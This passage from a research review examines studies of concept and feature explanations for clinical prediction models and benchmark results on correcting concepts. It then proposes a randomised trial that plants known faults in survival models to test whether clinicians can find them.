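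Senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as junior ones. They took slightly longer per patient with AICare than without it (132 seconds versus 114), while junior clinicians took less time (75 seconds versus 111). Only three junior clinicians had usable recordings, and neither change in time was statistically significant. Across all 16 participants, AICare reduced reported workload and increased confidence. Neither result is evidence that people found more errors, and greater confidence could make them less likely to look. Because the comparison condition had no AI, the study also can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions.

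### Trials that compare kinds of explanation

Few studies have compared concept explanations with feature explanations, and none of those described here counted the faults that each kind helped people find. *CHiRPE* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Five clinicians rated how clinically intuitive they found different explanations of predictions made from clinical text. On a scale from 1 to 7, bar charts of symptoms scored 4.4 and charts of individual words scored 1.8. Written summaries scored higher than both. Clinicians evidently prefer explanations based on symptoms, but a well-written explanation of a faulty model could get the same ratings.

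In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and doctors three kinds of explanation for five high-risk patients: scores for each feature's contribution, changes that would lower the prediction, and rules. The model predicted death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, an outcome close to the one in the COVID-19 study. Feature contributions had the largest positive effect on trust and reported understanding. The study did not test concept explanations. It also treats greater trust as a good result, whereas an audit needs explanations that lower a reviewer's trust when the model is wrong.

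*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial of concepts, which randomised 705 members of the public to four kinds of support. In one experiment people had to spot fraudulent emails, and in the other they had to tell two species of sparrow apart. The model used six concepts, such as time pressure in an email or a striped chest on a bird. Each person saw ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them.

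| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could edit | 83% | 83% |

The three kinds of AI support did not differ significantly in overall accuracy in either experiment. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. This is the best evidence here that concepts help people catch errors, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047) and did not recur in the bird experiment.

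About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. In the bird experiment, those who did edit them reached 86% accuracy, significantly better than the 79% reached when only the answer was shown. But people who choose to use a tool may be more careful anyway, so editing may not account for the whole difference.

The editing data are the most useful to an auditor, because they show how often people corrected wrong concepts and how often they changed right ones. With emails, people changed 22% of the wrong concept values and 9% of the right ones. With birds, where the concepts were easier to see, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. At these rates, if 10 out of 100 concept values were wrong, people would change about two wrong values and eight right ones with emails, and about three wrong and four or five right ones with birds. Some of those changes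 may have been experiments to see how the model reacted. Still, most of the wrong values went uncorrected, and any study of fault-finding has to count false alarms.

Other studies of concept explanations have similar gaps. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested lay people and dermatology experts. According to Bogani and colleagues, it gave some evidence that editing concepts helps when the model is inaccurate, but the lay groups had only 13 people each and no expert worked without concepts. In a melanoma study described in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), 116 clinicians diagnosed the same skin lesions three times, first alone, then with a model's diagnosis, and then with concept-style explanations as well. Everyone followed the same order, so practice could explain part of any improvement in the last phase. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck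 Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science students marked concepts that a model should not use. That task is close to an audit, but the study had only six sessions and no comparison group.

Most of this research also concerns explanations of single predictions. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), 69 studies used explanations of individual cases, nine combined these with explanations of the whole model, and only four used whole-model explanations alone. A doctor needs to know why one patient's score is high, but an auditor who reads a table of hazard ratios is judging the whole model. There is little research on how well people judge whole models.

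### When correcting concepts beats a black box

Even a reviewer who spots every wrong concept may not improve the predictions. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues studied this in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), using artificial data for which they knew every true concept and the rule that produced the outcome. The task was to sort pictures of robots into two types, with body features such as foot shape as the concepts. A neural network without concepts got 88% right. The table gives the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model under different conditions.

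| Concepts in the model | Who corrects them | No corrections | Up to one | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true concepts | Someone who is always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| The true concepts | A simulated expert, right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| The true concepts | A language model, right about 80% of the time | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
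| Concepts listed from a limited sample | Someone who is always right | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by an image model | Someone who is always right | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |

With the right concepts and a perfect reviewer, the concept model clearly beat the black box, and correcting one concept per robot was nearly enough. The simulated expert did best by correcting only the most important uncertain concept. Further corrections added more errors than they removed, and the model again performed worse than the black box. Hospitals should therefore direct reviewers to the few concepts that could change a patient's score, instead of asking them to confirm every concept.

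The language model was about as accurate as the expert overall but much less helpful. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, which was also the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two reviewers' answers about knees, each reviewer's corrections helped about as much as the other's had before. A reviewer's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much they will help if they and the model being reviewed are weak on the same concept. This could easily happen in a hospital, since a condition that staff rarely record is hard for both a classifier and a person reading charts to identify.

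The limited sample contained only six of ten kinds of feet, so the list had no concept for the feet of 40% of the robots in the test. Even with every concept corrected, the model was right about only 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the rest. Correcting the concepts on the list doesn't add the missing ones. The kidney team in San Francisco solved that problem by adding surgical concepts and refitting the model.

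When an image model had labelled the concepts, replacing the estimated probabilities with correct answers made the predictions much worse. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers replaced the probabilities with the model's own yes-or-no answers, without correcting any errors. The predictions had depended on concept leakage in the exact probabilities. The COVID-19 score also learns its concepts from imperfect labels and passes on exact probabilities, so a clinician's corrections could make its predictions worse too.

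The benchmark also casts doubt on the brain injury team's rule about the signs of weights. Skirzyński and colleagues stopped the model from giving knees a negative weight, although the true weight was negative. Before any corrections, this made the model more accurate, because it no longer relied on a concept that it detected no better than chance. Someone who checked only this accuracy would have approved the rule. But correcting all the concepts then improved accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight without the rule.

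A rule that rejects every unexpected sign also makes auditing harder, because such a sign is often the only visible evidence of a problem in the data. This was the case when asthma appeared to protect people from dying of pneumonia. With the rule, the table looks right, but the problem remains. In San Francisco, the large gap between the two campuses persisted after the team introduced the rule.

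Concept models had a much clearer advantage in another of the benchmarks, where models checked Sudoku boards and passed uncertain ones to a person. With a target of 99% accuracy, the standard concept model could decide about 80% of the boards by itself, while the network without concepts could decide under 3%. A Sudoku board is valid only if all 27 of its rows, columns and blocks are valid, and Skirzyński and colleagues expect the result to hold for other tasks where every part must be correct, such as checking forms. A Cox model adds up its inputs instead, so the advantage may not carry over to risk scores.

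### A trial that would answer the question

To learn whether concepts help people audit a survival score, researchers would have to plant known faults in matched models and randomly assign reviewers to different views of those models. They could start from real hospital records and simulate the event times with a formula that clinicians find plausible. They would then know which features affect the outcome, and a model without planted faults would have few faults.

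From the same records, they would fit a Cox model on raw features and another on learned concepts. The two should have nearly equal C-indices, say within 0.01, and similar calibration, because reviewers may search harder if they know that a model performs badly. Reviewers would fall into three groups:

| Group | What the reviewers see |
|---|---|
| Raw coefficients | The raw features and their hazard ratios |
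| Concept coefficients | The concepts and their hazard ratios |
| Full route | The concepts and their hazard ratios, the anchors, the concept coefficients, and each raw feature's total effect on example patients |

The faults should be ones that a reader could in principle notice in a list of coefficients. A model that fails in a subgroup or decays over time needs performance tests instead, so every group would get the same performance figures. Four suitable faults are:

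- **Data leakage.** The researchers copy some drug orders from after the event into the record from before it.
- **A proxy.** They make saline orders follow a nurse's suspicion that a patient is getting worse, while saline itself has no effect on the outcome.
- **Uneven recording.** They delete most obesity codes for outpatients and keep them for inpatients.
- **An implausible sign.** They give patients with asthma earlier treatment, so that asthma appears protective.

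A planted fault may affect one model more than the other. For example, the concept model's bottleneck could block most of the effect of a leaked drug order, leaving its reviewers little to find. Before the trial, the researchers should remove each fault, refit both models and measure how much the predictions change. If a fault barely affects the concept model, that counts in favour of the model's design, and reviewers who miss the fault should not be marked down for it.

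Concept models can also have faults that raw-feature models don't, such as an "obesity" classifier that mostly detects inpatients. The trial should include a few of these faults and report them separately, so that finding them doesn't count in the concept groups' favor when the groups are compared.

A precedent for deceiving clinicians in such a test is *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a study of insulin doses in which the researchers shuffled the explanations for ten cases without telling the doctors. But auditors expect to find problems, so reviewers in this trial should know that some models contain faults and some may not, but not how many do. Following the example of the apartment experiments, they should first read several patients' records and write down which features or concepts they expect to matter, and in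 which direction.

Each reviewer would assess four models in random order, three with two planted faults each and one with none. To report a fault, a reviewer would have to name the item and explain what is wrong with it. Two judges who don't know the reviewer's group would decide whether the explanation matches a planted fault. For example, flagging "inpatient" because its hazard ratio is large would not count as finding the leaked drug orders.

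The main outcome would be the share of planted faults that reviewers find. The study should also count false alarms, because otherwise reviewers could score best by flagging everything. It should count them per model, not per item, because the full route has many more items than the other views. If reviewers raise a reasonable objection that doesn't match a planted fault, the judges should record it separately.

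Hospitals pay for reviewers' time, so the researchers could allow 30 minutes per model and record when each reviewer reports each fault. Suppose reviewers of the full route find 60% of the faults in 30 minutes, and reviewers of raw coefficients find 50% in ten. A hospital might then do better to have two people check the raw coefficients independently, which would take 20 minutes of reviewer time instead of 30.

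The trial would need more clinicians than most studies of explanations have had. Suppose reviewers find 40% of the faults with raw coefficients and 55% with either view of the concepts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 2.5% significance level for each of the two comparisons, each group needs about 206 independent chances to find a fault. But each reviewer has six chances, and a good reviewer will tend to do well on all of them. If the correlation between a reviewer's results is 0.2, each group needs twice as many chances, 412, which requires 69 reviewers per group and 207 in total. Jabbour and colleagues recruited more than twice that many clinicians. But the survey by Brown and colleagues took 48 minutes on average, and only 39 of the 62 people who began it finished. At that rate, about 330 clinicians might have to start the trial.

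A smaller experiment could separate the effect of the display from that of the model. If both stages of a concept model are linear, the score is also a single weighted sum of the raw features. The researchers could show one group those total coefficients, another the concept coefficients and a third both layers. All three groups would review the same score with the same faults, so any difference in what they found would come from the display.
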